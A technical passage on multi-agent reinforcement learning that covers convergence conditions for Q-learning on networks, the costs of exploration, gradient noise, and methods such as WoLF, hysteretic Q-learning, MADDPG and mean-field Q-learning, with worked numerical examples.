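Hussain and colleagues (2024) put the agents on a network. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, using the same policy in all of them, and its reward is the sum of the payoffs. The key quantity is the influence bound δ, the most that an agent's reward for an action can change when one neighbour switches action. In matching pennies, the payoff for heads is −1 or 1 depending on the neighbour's action, so δ = 2.

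They prove that Q-learning, in the smooth form above, converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any start if every agent k satisfies

T_k > δ_k × (number of neighbours of k)

The proof compares two joint policies. The focal agent's rewards differ between them by at most δ times the sum of the neighbours' policy changes, which adds up over neighbours as in the drift bound. Exploration pulls the focal agent's policy back towards equal probabilities with a strength of at least T. If this pull is stronger than the neighbours' combined effect, the agents have only one resting point, and learning moves towards it.

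Consider 50 agents with an influence bound of 1:

| Network of 50 agents | Neighbours | Exploration rate that guarantees convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, every agent | 2 | above 2 |
| Star, outer agents | 1 | above 1 |
| Star, central agent | 49 | above 49 |
| Fully connected, every agent | 49 | above 49 |

A ring of 50,000 agents would also need only a rate above 2. The total number of agents does not appear in the condition.

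This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may settle at much lower rates. In matching pennies, the condition guarantees convergence for T above 2, although any positive T is enough. In the ring of three, the influence bound is 8.5 and only one other agent affects each reward, so the condition guarantees convergence for T above 8.5. Linearising the equations around the fixed point shows that small disturbances die out for T above about 1.8.

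Hussain and colleagues give a second condition that is often tighter. For each linked pair, the two agents' payoffs are added for every outcome to form a table. Let σ be the largest operator norm of these tables, which is the most by which any of them can stretch a vector. Learning converges if every T is above σ/2 times the largest number of neighbours. If all pairs are zero-sum, σ = 0 and any positive T is enough. If every link carries the same game, the largest number of neighbours can be replaced by the operator norm of the table of links. In a star of 50 agents, this lowers the multiplier from 49 to √49 = 7.

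#### Simulations on rings, stars and full networks

To check the theory, Hussain and colleagues ran Q-learning on a variant of rock-paper-scissors and on Shapley's game, in which another classic learning rule is known to cycle. They looked for the lowest exploration rate at which learning settled from all ten starting points. On a ring, that rate did not change as they added agents. On a fully connected network it rose in proportion to the number of agents, and on a star it rose more slowly. The rate was much lower for the rock-paper-scissors variant, where σ is about 0.05, than for Shapley's game, where it is 2.

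*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) combines networks with the random-payoff approach of Sanders and colleagues. Every agent has the same number of neighbours and plays a separate random game with each one. The condition for a stable fixed point also contains the number of neighbours but not the number of agents. For unrelated payoffs, the paper's equations give a stability boundary of √(e × neighbours), which is the formula above with neighbours in place of other players. In that model's units, the boundary is 2.3 for a ring and 11.5 for 49 neighbours.

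Here the boundary grows with the square root of the number of neighbours, whereas in the fully connected simulations it grew in direct proportion. The difference comes from the payoffs, because neighbours' effects on an agent partly cancel when every link carries an independent random game but can all push the same way when every link carries the same game.

In simulations of 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors, Hussain and Belardinelli found that an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for convergence on a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher rate. They warn that slow convergence can look like no convergence in a run of limited length, which may explain why their measured boundary lay above the theoretical one.

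#### Random networks

Few real networks are perfect rings, and Leonte and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to networks in which chance decides the links. In the simplest case, each pair of N agents is linked with probability p. An agent then has p(N − 1) neighbours on average. With probability at least 1 − ε, learning converges if every exploration rate exceeds a constant times

(N − 1)p + √( 2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/ε) ) + (2/3) ln(2N/ε)

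The constant is the σ from the earlier condition. The leading term is the average number of neighbours, and the other two account for random draws in which some agents have many more. If the average stays fixed as the network grows, the bound still rises, but only with the logarithm of N.

Leonte and colleagues tested this with up to 200 agents, running 50 simulations per setting. In a rock-paper-scissors variant with p = 0.05, a rate below 2 was enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents. For 150 agents and ε = 0.05, the formula guarantees convergence only for rates above about 4.9, so the bound is again cautious. With p = 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents. A densely linked group of 25 can therefore be less stable than a sparse group of 150.

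The theorem assumes that every link carries the same game, but the pattern also held in a game whose payoffs differed from link to link. In another test, 200 agents formed five communities, some more closely linked than others. Over 1,024 runs, agents in loosely linked communities tended to settle at lower exploration rates. A designer might therefore give each community its own rate, although the theorem sets the same minimum for all.

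All of these results concern games without states, in which the agents face the same payoffs at every step. Hussain and colleagues and Leonte and colleagues both name games with states as the next problem.

### What exploration costs

An exploration rate of T = 49 would make agents settle, but their policies would barely respond to rewards. If one of two actions earns 10 more than the other, an agent chooses it 99% of the time with T = 2 and 55% of the time with T = 49.

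Hussain and colleagues measure this loss exactly. At a quantal response equilibrium, the most that an agent could gain by switching to its best response is

T × ( ln x_max − Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ )

where x_max is the probability of its most likely action. With two actions the bracket is never larger than 0.28, with ten it is never larger than 1.10, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of actions. An agent with two actions could therefore gain up to 0.56 by deviating at T = 2, and up to 13.6 at T = 49. The learned point is only near a Nash equilibrium, and the distance can grow with the exploration needed to reach it.

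The gain from deviating also doesn't fully measure the lost reward. In the road game, rates above about 1.7 leave only one equilibrium, in which both cars choose at random. At T = 2, each car takes the side street 53% of the time and could gain only 0.12 by switching to its best response. The cars are very close to a Nash equilibrium by that measure, but together they earn about 10.3 per trip, compared with 14 on separate roads.

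One way to bring agents closer to a Nash equilibrium is to start with high exploration and lower it gradually. Hussain and colleagues propose a scheme in which a central controller lowers the exploration rate of whichever agent has the most to gain by deviating, and stops when learning no longer settles. In 500 random games with 15 agents on a ring, the agents generally ended closer to a Nash equilibrium. However, the controller has to observe every agent's policy, so the learners are no longer fully independent.

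### When each neighbour's influence shrinks

In the network games above, rewards add up over neighbours, so an agent's total reward can vary more when it has more neighbours. If the reward is instead the average over 49 neighbours, and payoffs vary by at most 1, a single neighbour can change it by at most 1/49. The influence bound times the number of neighbours is then 49 × 1/49 = 1, and an exploration rate above 1 guarantees convergence in a full network as well as in a ring. A large group is harder to stabilise only if each agent's influence doesn't shrink in proportion as the group grows.

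Averaging over more neighbours also makes their combined behaviour more predictable. If each neighbour chooses one of two actions at random, the share choosing the first has a standard deviation of 0.25 with 4 neighbours and 0.05 with 100. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Hua and Liu (2026) studied Q-learners whose rewards are averages over their neighbours and also depend on a shared resource that the agents' behaviour builds up or depletes. They replaced each agent's neighbours with the population average and compared the resulting predictions with simulations on four kinds of network. The prediction error generally fell as the population and the average number of neighbours grew.

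A predictable population may still not settle. In the same model, the outcome could depend strongly on the agents' initial values and the initial resource level. If all agents react to the same average, they may also all react at once.

Suppose N drivers choose each day between two identical roads, and the delay on a road in minutes equals the number of cars on it. Every day, each driver lowers the probability of taking the slower road by 0.005 for each minute of difference in delay. If the share of drivers on the first road is 0.5 + d today, it will be 0.5 + (1 − 0.01N)d tomorrow. With 100 drivers, the roads balance after one day. With 150, the imbalance switches sides every day but halves each time. With 250, it switches sides and grows by half every day, until all the drivers switch roads together every day.

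*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves the much more general result that, in congestion games with very large populations, standard learning rules, including gradient descent, produce a form of chaos in which some pairs of runs endlessly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. The classical convergence guarantees avoid this by dividing the learning rate by the largest possible congestion. In the example, 250 drivers would settle with a learning rate of 0.004 instead of 0.01. But with this scaling, each driver reacts less to a given delay as the population grows.

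### Noise in the learning signal

Everything above leaves out sampling noise. Real learners estimate rewards from experience, and in a large group the estimates can become very noisy even if no other agent is learning.

The problem is clearest for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's action probabilities directly instead of deriving the policy from Q-values. After each trial, the agent raises the probability of the action it took if the result was good and lowers it if the result was bad. Averaged over many trials, these changes move the policy in a direction that raises expected reward, but any single change depends on what all the other agents happened to do.

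In a simple example, N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and everyone's reward is the number of agents that chose 1, minus its mean of N/2. The focal agent's estimate of the gradient from one trial is (a − ½) times the reward, where a is its own choice. The true gradient is 0.25 for any N. The variance of the estimate is (N − 1)/16, all of it from the other agents' choices. With 2 agents, the standard deviation is 0.25, as large as the true gradient. With 101 agents, it is 2.5, ten times as large. Averaging trials until the standard error is a tenth of the true gradient takes 100 trials with 2 agents and 10,000 with 101.

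Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance in general as approximately

σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others

where σ²_self comes from the agent's own exploration and σ²_others from that of each other agent. They measured it in a game in which N agents each place one unit of demand on one of N resources and share the cost of congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, which is a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents. The number of samples needed for the same precision rises by the same factor.

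They also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. With 2 agents, their low-noise method did about as well as two standard policy-gradient methods. With 10 agents, the standard methods scored about −29 and the low-noise method −9.7, where higher is better. We can't attribute the gap to noise alone, because the low-noise method also received guidance from a model of how an efficient system distributes its load.

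Low variance in the gradient estimates does not always mean that learning is easy. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a cooperative game with two actions per agent in which the variance falls as agents join, but the chance that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially. This happens, for example, when the agents receive a reward of 1 only if they all pick the first action. Ten agents choosing at random succeed on average once in 1,024 trials, and every other trial gives a gradient estimate of zero, so the estimates vary little but rarely contain any information.

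Noisy updates also add to drift because they move an agent's policy in a partly random direction. Centralised training, in which the learner sees every agent's actions, can keep the drift out of the estimates by valuing joint actions, but it can add noise. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) compares gradients that use the value of the joint action with those that use only the value of the agent's own action. The difference in variance comes from how much the joint value varies with the other agents' actions when the agent's own action is fixed.

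## Ways to steady learning without ranking the neighbours

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the ways of coping with other learners into five categories, from the simplest to the most sophisticated:

| Category | How the focal agent treats the others | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | As a fixed part of the environment | Independent Q-learning |
| Forget | As changing, so recent experience counts for more | WoLF |
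| Respond to target opponents | As one of a few kinds of agent chosen in advance | Minimax-Q |
| Learn opponent models | As agents whose current policies it can estimate | MDP-CL |
| Theory of mind | As agents that are reasoning about it in turn | Level-k reasoning |

Some remedies fit none of these neatly, because they change when the agents update or what the learner sees during training.

### Ignoring the others

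Independent learners often do well despite the drift. The 2021 comparison by Lee and colleagues, which included the Pong and landmark games above, also tested independent deep Q-learning on a cooperative version of Space Invaders in which two players shared all rewards. The method did well, but Lee and colleagues point out that the players can move through each other, so they hardly need to coordinate.

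Independent PPO had weaker results, winning no more than half its games of Pong. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to a policy in one update. MAPPO, its best-known multi-agent version, did better than the independent learners in Space Invaders. MAPPO adds a centralised critic, a network that estimates values from all agents' information and is used only to train the policies.

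These were small tests, with two to four agents and no tuning of any method's settings. Agents with the same observations and actions shared one network, which may have helped the independent learners in Pong because the network learned to play both sides.

Even in games where drift matters more than in Pong, a learner can keep up if the others change slowly enough.

### Smaller steps and taking turns

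One way to slow the drift is to limit how far each agent may move in one update. To guarantee, by the drift bound above, that the focal agent's transition rule shifts by no more than 0.1 per round in any environment, each of 99 other agents can change its action probabilities by a total of only about 0.001. With 999 others, the limit is 0.0001, so the guarantee slows each agent's learning in proportion to the size of the group.

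PPO keeps the same limit however many agents there are. It usually discourages updates that raise or lower the probability of an action by more than about 20%. If 99 agents each change by that much, the bound is far above 2, the largest shift possible, so it guarantees nothing.

Another way is to let only one agent update at a time. Suppose both cars in the road game are on the main road and switch to their best responses at the same time. Both move to the side street, earn 2 each, and then move back. If they take turns, the first car moves to the side street, the second does best by staying where it is, and learning stops.

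In a potential game with finitely many joint actions, learning in turns always reaches a point where no agent can gain by switching, because every improvement raises the potential. In matching pennies it never does, since one of the two players can always gain by switching. Learning in turns is also slow. If each agent needs 1,000 steps of fresh experience to find its best response, a round with 100 agents takes 100,000 steps.

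### Forgetting at the right speed

A learner can keep up with its partners only if its estimates discount old experience quickly enough. In the matching game, with a constant learning rate of 0.1, the average estimate for B overtakes the one for A after 9 tries of each action instead of more than 1,500. But the estimates then keep fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. At a rate of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.03, but the switch takes 92 tries of each action.

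This compromise gets harder with more agents. Their combined policies can drift further between updates, so a learner needs to forget faster, but their random choices also add noise, so it needs a longer memory.

Under the WoLF principle ("win or learn fast"), an agent uses a high learning rate while losing and a low one while winning. With this rule, Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, sought a learner that finds a best response when the other agents' policies converge and whose own policy also converges. In the version that is easiest to analyse, an agent is winning if its current policy earns more against the others than its equilibrium policy would.

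Matching pennies shows why this helps. If each agent changes its probability of heads at a speed proportional to how much it gains by doing so, and both have the same learning rate, they circle the equilibrium as before. The result changes when the losing agent learns four times as fast as the winning one. Suppose A starts by showing heads 80% of the time and B 50%. B starts to favour tails and wins, so it moves slowly, while A moves quickly back towards 50%. When A gets there, B has fallen only to 35%, compared with 20% under equal learning rates. The distance to the equilibrium halves in this way every quarter turn, so after one full turn A shows heads 52% of the time.

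The convergence proof covers only two agents with two actions each, both using the rule. The practical version, WoLF-PHC, compares an agent's current policy with its own average policy, so the agent doesn't need to know the equilibrium or anything about other agents. The computation per agent therefore does not grow with the size of the group.

An agent also has to forget old estimates for actions it rarely takes. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning divides the learning rate by the probability of choosing the action, so an action with a 1% probability gets steps 100 times as large when chosen. All Q-values then change at the same average speed, which is an assumption in the previous section's smooth equations for Q-learning.

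### Forgiving partners for their mistakes

WoLF speeds up learning when an agent is doing badly. In cooperative games, however, it can be better to learn more slowly from bad results, because a partner's exploration may have caused them. Hysteretic Q-learning does this by using a learning rate α when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse.

The usual test is the climbing game, in which two agents always receive the same reward:

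| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Play b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Play c | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If the partner picks at random, the average rewards are −6.3 for a, −7.7 for b and 3.7 for c, so an ordinary learner moves towards c and misses the reward of 11. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the estimates instead settle around 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so a looks best.

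Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, ran 3,000 trials of this game and of the penalty game described earlier, with a penalty of 100. They counted how often the agents ended on a best joint action:

| Learner | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Q-learning that ignores all bad results | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

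Ignoring every bad result fails in the penalty game because two joint actions are equally good. Each agent values its first and third actions at 10 and picks one of them, so the two agents mismatch half the time. A small β lets them learn from the mismatches.

Each agent's table covers its own actions but not its partners'. In a chase with four predators that saw only rough directions and distances, each hysteretic learner needed 16⁴ × 5 = 327,680 entries. A table of joint actions would have needed about 41 million, which Matignon and colleagues considered too big to test. The hysteretic predators learned to surround the prey, but ordinary independent learners had found no useful strategy after 10 million steps.

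However, the method doesn't distinguish a partner's mistake from bad luck. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. The hysteretic estimate settles around 5.3, so the agent prefers this action to a certain reward of 4. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same tendency towards poor policies under misleading random rewards. Lenient learners reduce the problem by ignoring fewer bad results as they gain experience with an action, which moves the estimate towards the true average.

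Forgiveness also works less well with more partners. Suppose an action pays 11 if all partners choose it too and 0 otherwise, and each partner picks at random among three actions. With one partner, the hysteretic estimate is 9.2. With four, it is 1.2, so a safe action worth 5 looks better. Forgiveness has no basis in a competitive game, because an opponent's damaging move is usually deliberate.

### Correcting old experience

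The simplest ways to deal with stale data in a replay buffer are to keep the buffer short or not use one. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep a long buffer.

One is to weight each sample by how likely the others' actions are now, compared with when the agent recorded it:

weight = μ_now(b | s) / μ_then(b | s)

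In the matching game, the partner used to play A with probability 0.8 and now plays it with probability 0.3. Old samples in which it played A get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and those in which it played B get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average reward for playing A is 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 = 0.3, which is the correct value for the partner's new policy.

The correction is exact if every agent sees the full state, but it reduces the effective number of samples. A common estimate of that number is the sample count divided by the average squared weight, which here is 2.56. With one partner, 10,000 old samples are therefore equivalent to about 3,900 fresh ones. With ten partners that all changed in this way, the weights multiply, so the average square becomes 2.56¹⁰, or about 12,000, and the 10,000 samples are equivalent to less than one fresh sample.

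The other fix is to time-stamp each agent's observations. Foerster and colleagues added the training iteration and the current exploration rate to them, so a network can learn different values for partners early and late in training.

Both repairs were tested in the video game StarCraft, where three or five soldiers, each controlled by its own agent, fought an equal number controlled by the game. With networks that have no memory, the time stamp improved results greatly, while the weights helped only slightly, even with limits to keep them from becoming extreme. As exploration fell to 2%, most weights became tiny, so few samples still had much effect on learning. With networks that have memory, the gains were smaller, and neither repair helped in the three-soldier battles. Such a network can partly infer the stage of training from what it sees, since allies that move at random must be early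 in their training.

An uncorrected buffer still beat no buffer in every setting, so old data did less harm in this game than a lack of varied data. This fits the finding that independent learners often cope with non-stationarity. The time stamp stays the same size however many agents there are, but it identifies only policies the other agents used during this training run, so it doesn't help with an unfamiliar partner.

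### Assuming, modelling and outguessing

The three remaining categories all involve some expectation of what the other agents will do. Minimax-Q uses the most pessimistic one. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the highest value the agent can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. This value doesn't depend on the opponent's policy, so changes in that policy don't affect it. The pessimism suits zero-sum games, but in the road game it keeps both cars on the main road, where together they earn 10 instead of 14.

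Nash-Q assumes that all agents will play an equilibrium. Each agent must observe the others' rewards as well as their actions, and if there are several equilibria, as in the road game, the agents must somehow settle on the same one.

An agent can avoid fixed assumptions by learning a model of the others. MDP-CL, a method for two-player repeated games, first acts at random to build a model of its opponent and computes the best policy against it. It then builds a second model from newer data and starts over if the two models differ by more than a set threshold. This works only if the opponent keeps the same strategy for long enough. If each of 100 agents changes its strategy once every 1,000 steps, one of them changes every 10 steps on average.

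Hyper-Q avoids restarting by making its estimate of the others' policies part of the state. The Q-values can then stay valid while the policies change, but the table grows quickly with the number of partners. If each policy has three actions and the agent rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible policies for one partner and about 1.25 billion combinations for five.

Theory-of-mind methods also model how the other agents reason. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 driver picks a road at random. A level-1 driver expects a level-0 opponent, finds that the side street earns 5.5 on average, and takes it. A level-2 driver expects a level-1 opponent and stays on the main road. A level-1 and a level-2 driver would share the roads perfectly, but two level-2 drivers would both stay on the main road.

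Deeper reasoning also takes a lot of computation. In interactive POMDPs, a family of methods, the number of planning problems grows as M^ℓ, where M is the number of models at each level and ℓ is the number of levels, so ten models and three levels give about 1,000. Researchers have still applied such methods to more than a thousand agents. One variant groups agents with similar behaviour and treats each group as a single agent.

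### Reading another agent's policy

An agent can hardly read another agent's policy directly, instead of inferring it from behaviour, when that policy is a neural network. Lin and colleagues note that a policy network can have millions of parameters or more, and that a network large enough to read another would itself be harder to read. Many different sets of parameters also give the same policy, because reordering the units in a hidden layer leaves the policy unchanged. A layer of 128 units, the size used in the StarCraft tests, has about 10²¹⁵ orderings.

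Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the networks with short computer programs. A language model reads the other agent's program and writes one that responds to it. The program then runs in the game, and the model revises it using the error messages and rewards. The two agents take turns, and the procedure returns the pair of programs that earned the highest total reward.

In the climbing game and two other coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint action. Results were unstable on a harder task, in which two agents had to collect food together on a grid, and performance dropped in later steps. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

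The matrix games are weak evidence about drift, because a language model with access to the payoffs can pick the best joint action without learning anything from its partner. Every test also used only two agents with shared interests. With hundreds of agents, each would have to read hundreds of programs and respond again whenever one of them changed.

### A critic that sees every action

Centralised critics remove the drift from the data. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* introduced MADDPG, in which each agent has a policy that uses only its own observations and a critic that sees all observations and actions during training. In the notation used above, the reason for giving the critic this information is

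P(s′ | s, a, b, μ) = P(s′ | s, a, b) = P(s′ | s, a, b, μ′)

Once we know the others' actions b, it doesn't matter which policies produced them. The rule P_focal changed because it averaged over b with the weights μ. The critic takes b as an input, so it needs no average and doesn't depend on μ. An old experience therefore remains a correct example of what follows from s, a and b.

The critic learns by moving its estimate Q(s, a, b) towards the target

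y = r + γ Q(s′, a′, b′)

where a′ and b′ are the actions that slowly updated copies of the agents' policies would choose in s′. The reward and the next state come from fixed rules, but b′ still depends on the others' policies. The target is therefore fully stationary only if those policies stand still or there is no next step. Because the learner recomputes b′ each time it uses an old sample, it at least uses recent policies instead of those from the time of recording.

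The matching game has no next step, and the critic holds four values, 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch. These values stay the same when the partner's policy changes. To revalue its actions, the focal agent only needs the partner's new policy, which gives 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

The best action has still changed, though, and the agent has to follow it. A critic makes the estimates reliable without making the agents converge. In matching pennies, agents with a perfect critic would keep circling, because the circles in the previous section arise even when every agent knows its average rewards exactly.

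The main test of MADDPG that measures success or failure has a speaker that knows which of three landmarks is the target and a listener that has to go there. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the independent version of the same method, and 24.8% for deep Q-learning. The gap doesn't measure the effect of drift alone, because the listener's task also depends on hidden information. A second version, in which each agent learned models of the other agents' policies instead of having access to them, had the same success rate, although some of the models were quite inaccurate.

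The same paper also trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for every episode, so that opponents could not adapt to a single policy. These agents beat agents with only one policy, but the method required training more networks.

According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG was no longer widely used by 2024, because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better. The centralised critic, however, has become standard.

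### Why the critic fails with hundreds of agents

With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions and 500 agents have about 10³⁴⁹, too many for a table to hold a value for each. A neural network can replace the table because its input grows only in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent contributes 100 observed numbers and five inputs for its action, 500 agents give 52,500 inputs. A critic whose first layer has 64 units, as in MADDPG, then has 3.4 million weights in that layer, and 500 separate critics have 1.7 billion such weights. Cooperative agents can share one critic, but agents with different rewards need their own.

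The lack of data is a more basic problem than network size. MADDPG's buffer holds a million experiences, which cover almost none of the 10³⁴⁹ joint actions, so the critic has to estimate the value of nearly every joint action from similar ones. If only five of the other 499 agents affect the focal agent, the critic has to learn which five they are from rewards and transitions, while the remaining 494 inputs vary at random and make it easy to fit chance patterns.

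*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* suggests restricting each critic to the agents in its neighbourhood, but leaves this to future work. This would make the critic's input smaller, though it would still grow with the number of neighbours. An average of the neighbours' actions is the same size for five neighbours as for 500.

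## Replacing the neighbours by their average

Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each agent Q-values that depend on the state, its own action and the mean action of its neighbours. The method codes each neighbour's action as a vector with a single 1 and averages the vectors to get the mean action. If up is coded as (1, 0) and down as (0, 1), three neighbours going up and one going down give a mean action of (0.75, 0.25). The term "mean field" comes from physics, where an average stands in for the separate effects of many particles.

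For 500 agents with five actions each, averaging the neighbours' actions reduces about 10³⁴⁹ joint actions to about 13 billion combinations of an agent's own action and a mean action. A neural network can also interpolate between similar mean actions. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) makes a similar comparison for tables of other agents' states. With 100 agents and five possible states each, listing every agent's state multiplies the size of the table by about 10⁷⁰, while counting the agents in each state multiplies it by at most 50 billion.

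### From joint actions to a mean action

Yang and colleagues first assume that the value of a joint action is an average of pairwise values:

Q(s, a, a₁, …, aₙ) = (1/n) Σ Q(s, a, aₖ)

Here a is the focal agent's action, and the sum runs over its n neighbours. Averaging pairwise values limits which rewards the formula can represent. Suppose a hunter earns 10 only if both of its neighbours join the hunt. The average must put the value of one helper halfway between the values of none and two, so it can't represent rewards of 0, 0 and 10 for zero, one and two helpers.

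The next step writes each neighbour's action as the mean action plus a deviation, aₖ = ā + δₖ, and applies Taylor's theorem around ā:

Q(s, a, aₖ) = Q(s, a, ā) + g · δₖ + ½ δₖ · Hₖ δₖ

The vector g is the slope of Q at the mean action, and Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between ā and aₖ. The slope is the same for every neighbour, so the average of the first-order terms is g times the average deviation. Deviations from an average always add up to zero. In the example above, three neighbours have δ = (0.25, −0.25) and the fourth has (−0.75, 0.75). The first-order term therefore vanishes exactly, and what remains is

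Q(s, a, a₁, …, aₙ) = Q(s, a, ā) + (1/2n) Σ δₖ · Hₖ δₖ

MF-Q drops the last sum. Yang and colleagues show that each term in it lies between −2M and 2M, where M is the fastest rate at which the slope of Q can change, so the error is at most M. They argue that if the neighbours are alike and interact only locally, positive and negative terms tend to cancel. We can tighten the bound. The average squared length of the deviations is 1 − Σ ā_b², where ā_b is the share of neighbours taking action b, so the error is at most (M/2)(1 − Σ ā_b²). The error is zero if all neighbours take the same action and at most M/4 if they split evenly between two actions.

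The second-order terms don't always cancel. Suppose x is 1 for a neighbour that goes up and 0 for one that goes down, and the pairwise value is x². If half the neighbours go up, the average pairwise value is 0.5, but the formula at the mean action gives 0.5² = 0.25. The gap is the same with 4 neighbours as with 4,000 because every second-order term has the same sign.

With discrete actions, however, this error depends on an arbitrary choice of how to fill in the pairwise value between actions. A single neighbour either goes up or doesn't, so the pairwise value is defined only at x = 0 and x = 1. If we join those two points with a straight line, the second derivatives are zero and the mean action reproduces the pairwise average exactly. The pairwise assumption therefore limits the derivation, but it doesn't bind the trained network, which learns Q(s, a, ā) directly from the rewards that follow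 each mean action. The network can assign the hunter values of 0, 0 and 10 for shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, although it still can't represent which neighbour did what.

### The learning loop

MF-Q repeats five steps:

1. Each agent draws an action from its Boltzmann policy, using the Q-values for the mean action of the previous step.
2. Each agent averages its neighbours' new actions.
3. The agents act, and the learner stores the state, actions, rewards, next state and mean actions in a replay buffer.
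4. The learner draws samples and computes the target r + γv(s′). The value v(s′) is the average of the agent's Q-values in s′, weighted by the probabilities of its own actions there.
5. The learner moves Q(s, a, ā) towards the target.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, so each agent has four neighbours. Every agent goes up or down, and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 neighbours make the same choice. The game has no states, so the target is just the reward. Suppose an agent and all its neighbours go down. The agent earns 2.0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its entry for going down while no neighbour goes up moves from 0.82 to

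0.82 + 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.82) = 0.938

After 24 such rewards the entry passes 1.9. The table has ten entries, one for each combination of action and possible share. An independent learner would have two entries, and its entry for going down would mix rewards from −2 to 2, depending on what the neighbours did.

In the first step, an agent needs the mean action to choose its own, but the mean action depends on what everyone chooses. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Mean Field Games*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. MF-Q avoids it by using the previous mean action, but this can lower reward because agents respond to what their neighbours did last time. The delay hardly matters in the grid game once the neighbours have settled. In other cases it can make agents overreact together, like the drivers in the earlier example who all switched roads every day.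 Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues instead propose that each agent learn its own estimate of the current mean field.

The method also breaks down when some agents are idle. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Yang, 2026) points out that the mean action is then undefined, and that reusing an idle agent's last action adds a bias that doesn't shrink as the population grows. The paper replaces the mean action with the share of agents in each situation, such as each position or queue, which is defined whether or not agents act. In a resource selection game and a queueing game, agents trained this way did about equally well whether one or all of them acted at each step.

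### The convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that in games with finitely many states, the MF-Q values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The conditions on learning rates, exploration and rewards are the same as for ordinary Q-learning, and the proof needs two further assumptions:

- The exploration rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that agents never stop exploring.
- In every state and at every moment of training, the current Q-values form a one-step game with an equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point.

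At a global optimum, every agent receives its highest possible payoff. At a saddle point, no agent gains by changing its own policy or loses when the others change theirs. The grid game has a global optimum, because everyone earns 2 if all agents go up. Matching pennies has a saddle point.

The road game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. A car earns the most, 9, on an empty side street, and both cars can't have that at once. The equilibria in which the cars use separate roads aren't saddle points, because the car on the side street drops from 9 to 2 if the other joins it. The random equilibrium isn't one either, because a car's average drops from 5 to about 3.3 if the other always takes the side street. The assumption therefore excludes even a simple conflict over a shared road, and it must hold for every one-step game that comes up during training. Yang and colleagues call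 it a strong constraint, but they found that MF-Q seemed to converge in practice without it.

The exploration rate T causes another difficulty. The proof relies on a proposition that policies settle when agents repeatedly respond to the mean action. The proposition is stated for a sufficiently low T, but its derivation requires a high one, T > K/2, where K limits how fast the Q-values change with the actions. The need for a high rate is consistent with the earlier results in which exploration steadies learning. However, the theorem also assumes that T falls towards zero, so T eventually drops below K/2 and the proposition no longer applies. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about late training, and most of the evidence for MF-Q is experimental.

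### Gaussian Squeeze, the Ising model and a battle

In Gaussian Squeeze, N agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 9, and all receive a reward that depends on the sum x:

G(x) = x exp( −(x − 400)² / 200² )

The reward peaks when x is about 445. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and an actor-critic version, MF-AC, with three kinds of independent Q-learner and a variant of MADDPG, the method with a centralised critic. With 100 agents, every method did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC learned to allocate the total well after a few iterations, while the other four failed to learn.

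The test with 100 agents is easy, because random choices add up to 450 on average and already earn about 98% of the maximum. With 1,000 agents, random choices add up to about 4,500, where the reward is practically zero, so the agents have to find the small region in which their choices noticeably change the reward. The game also suits a mean-field method, since the reward depends only on the sum, and the shares of agents choosing each number determine the sum.

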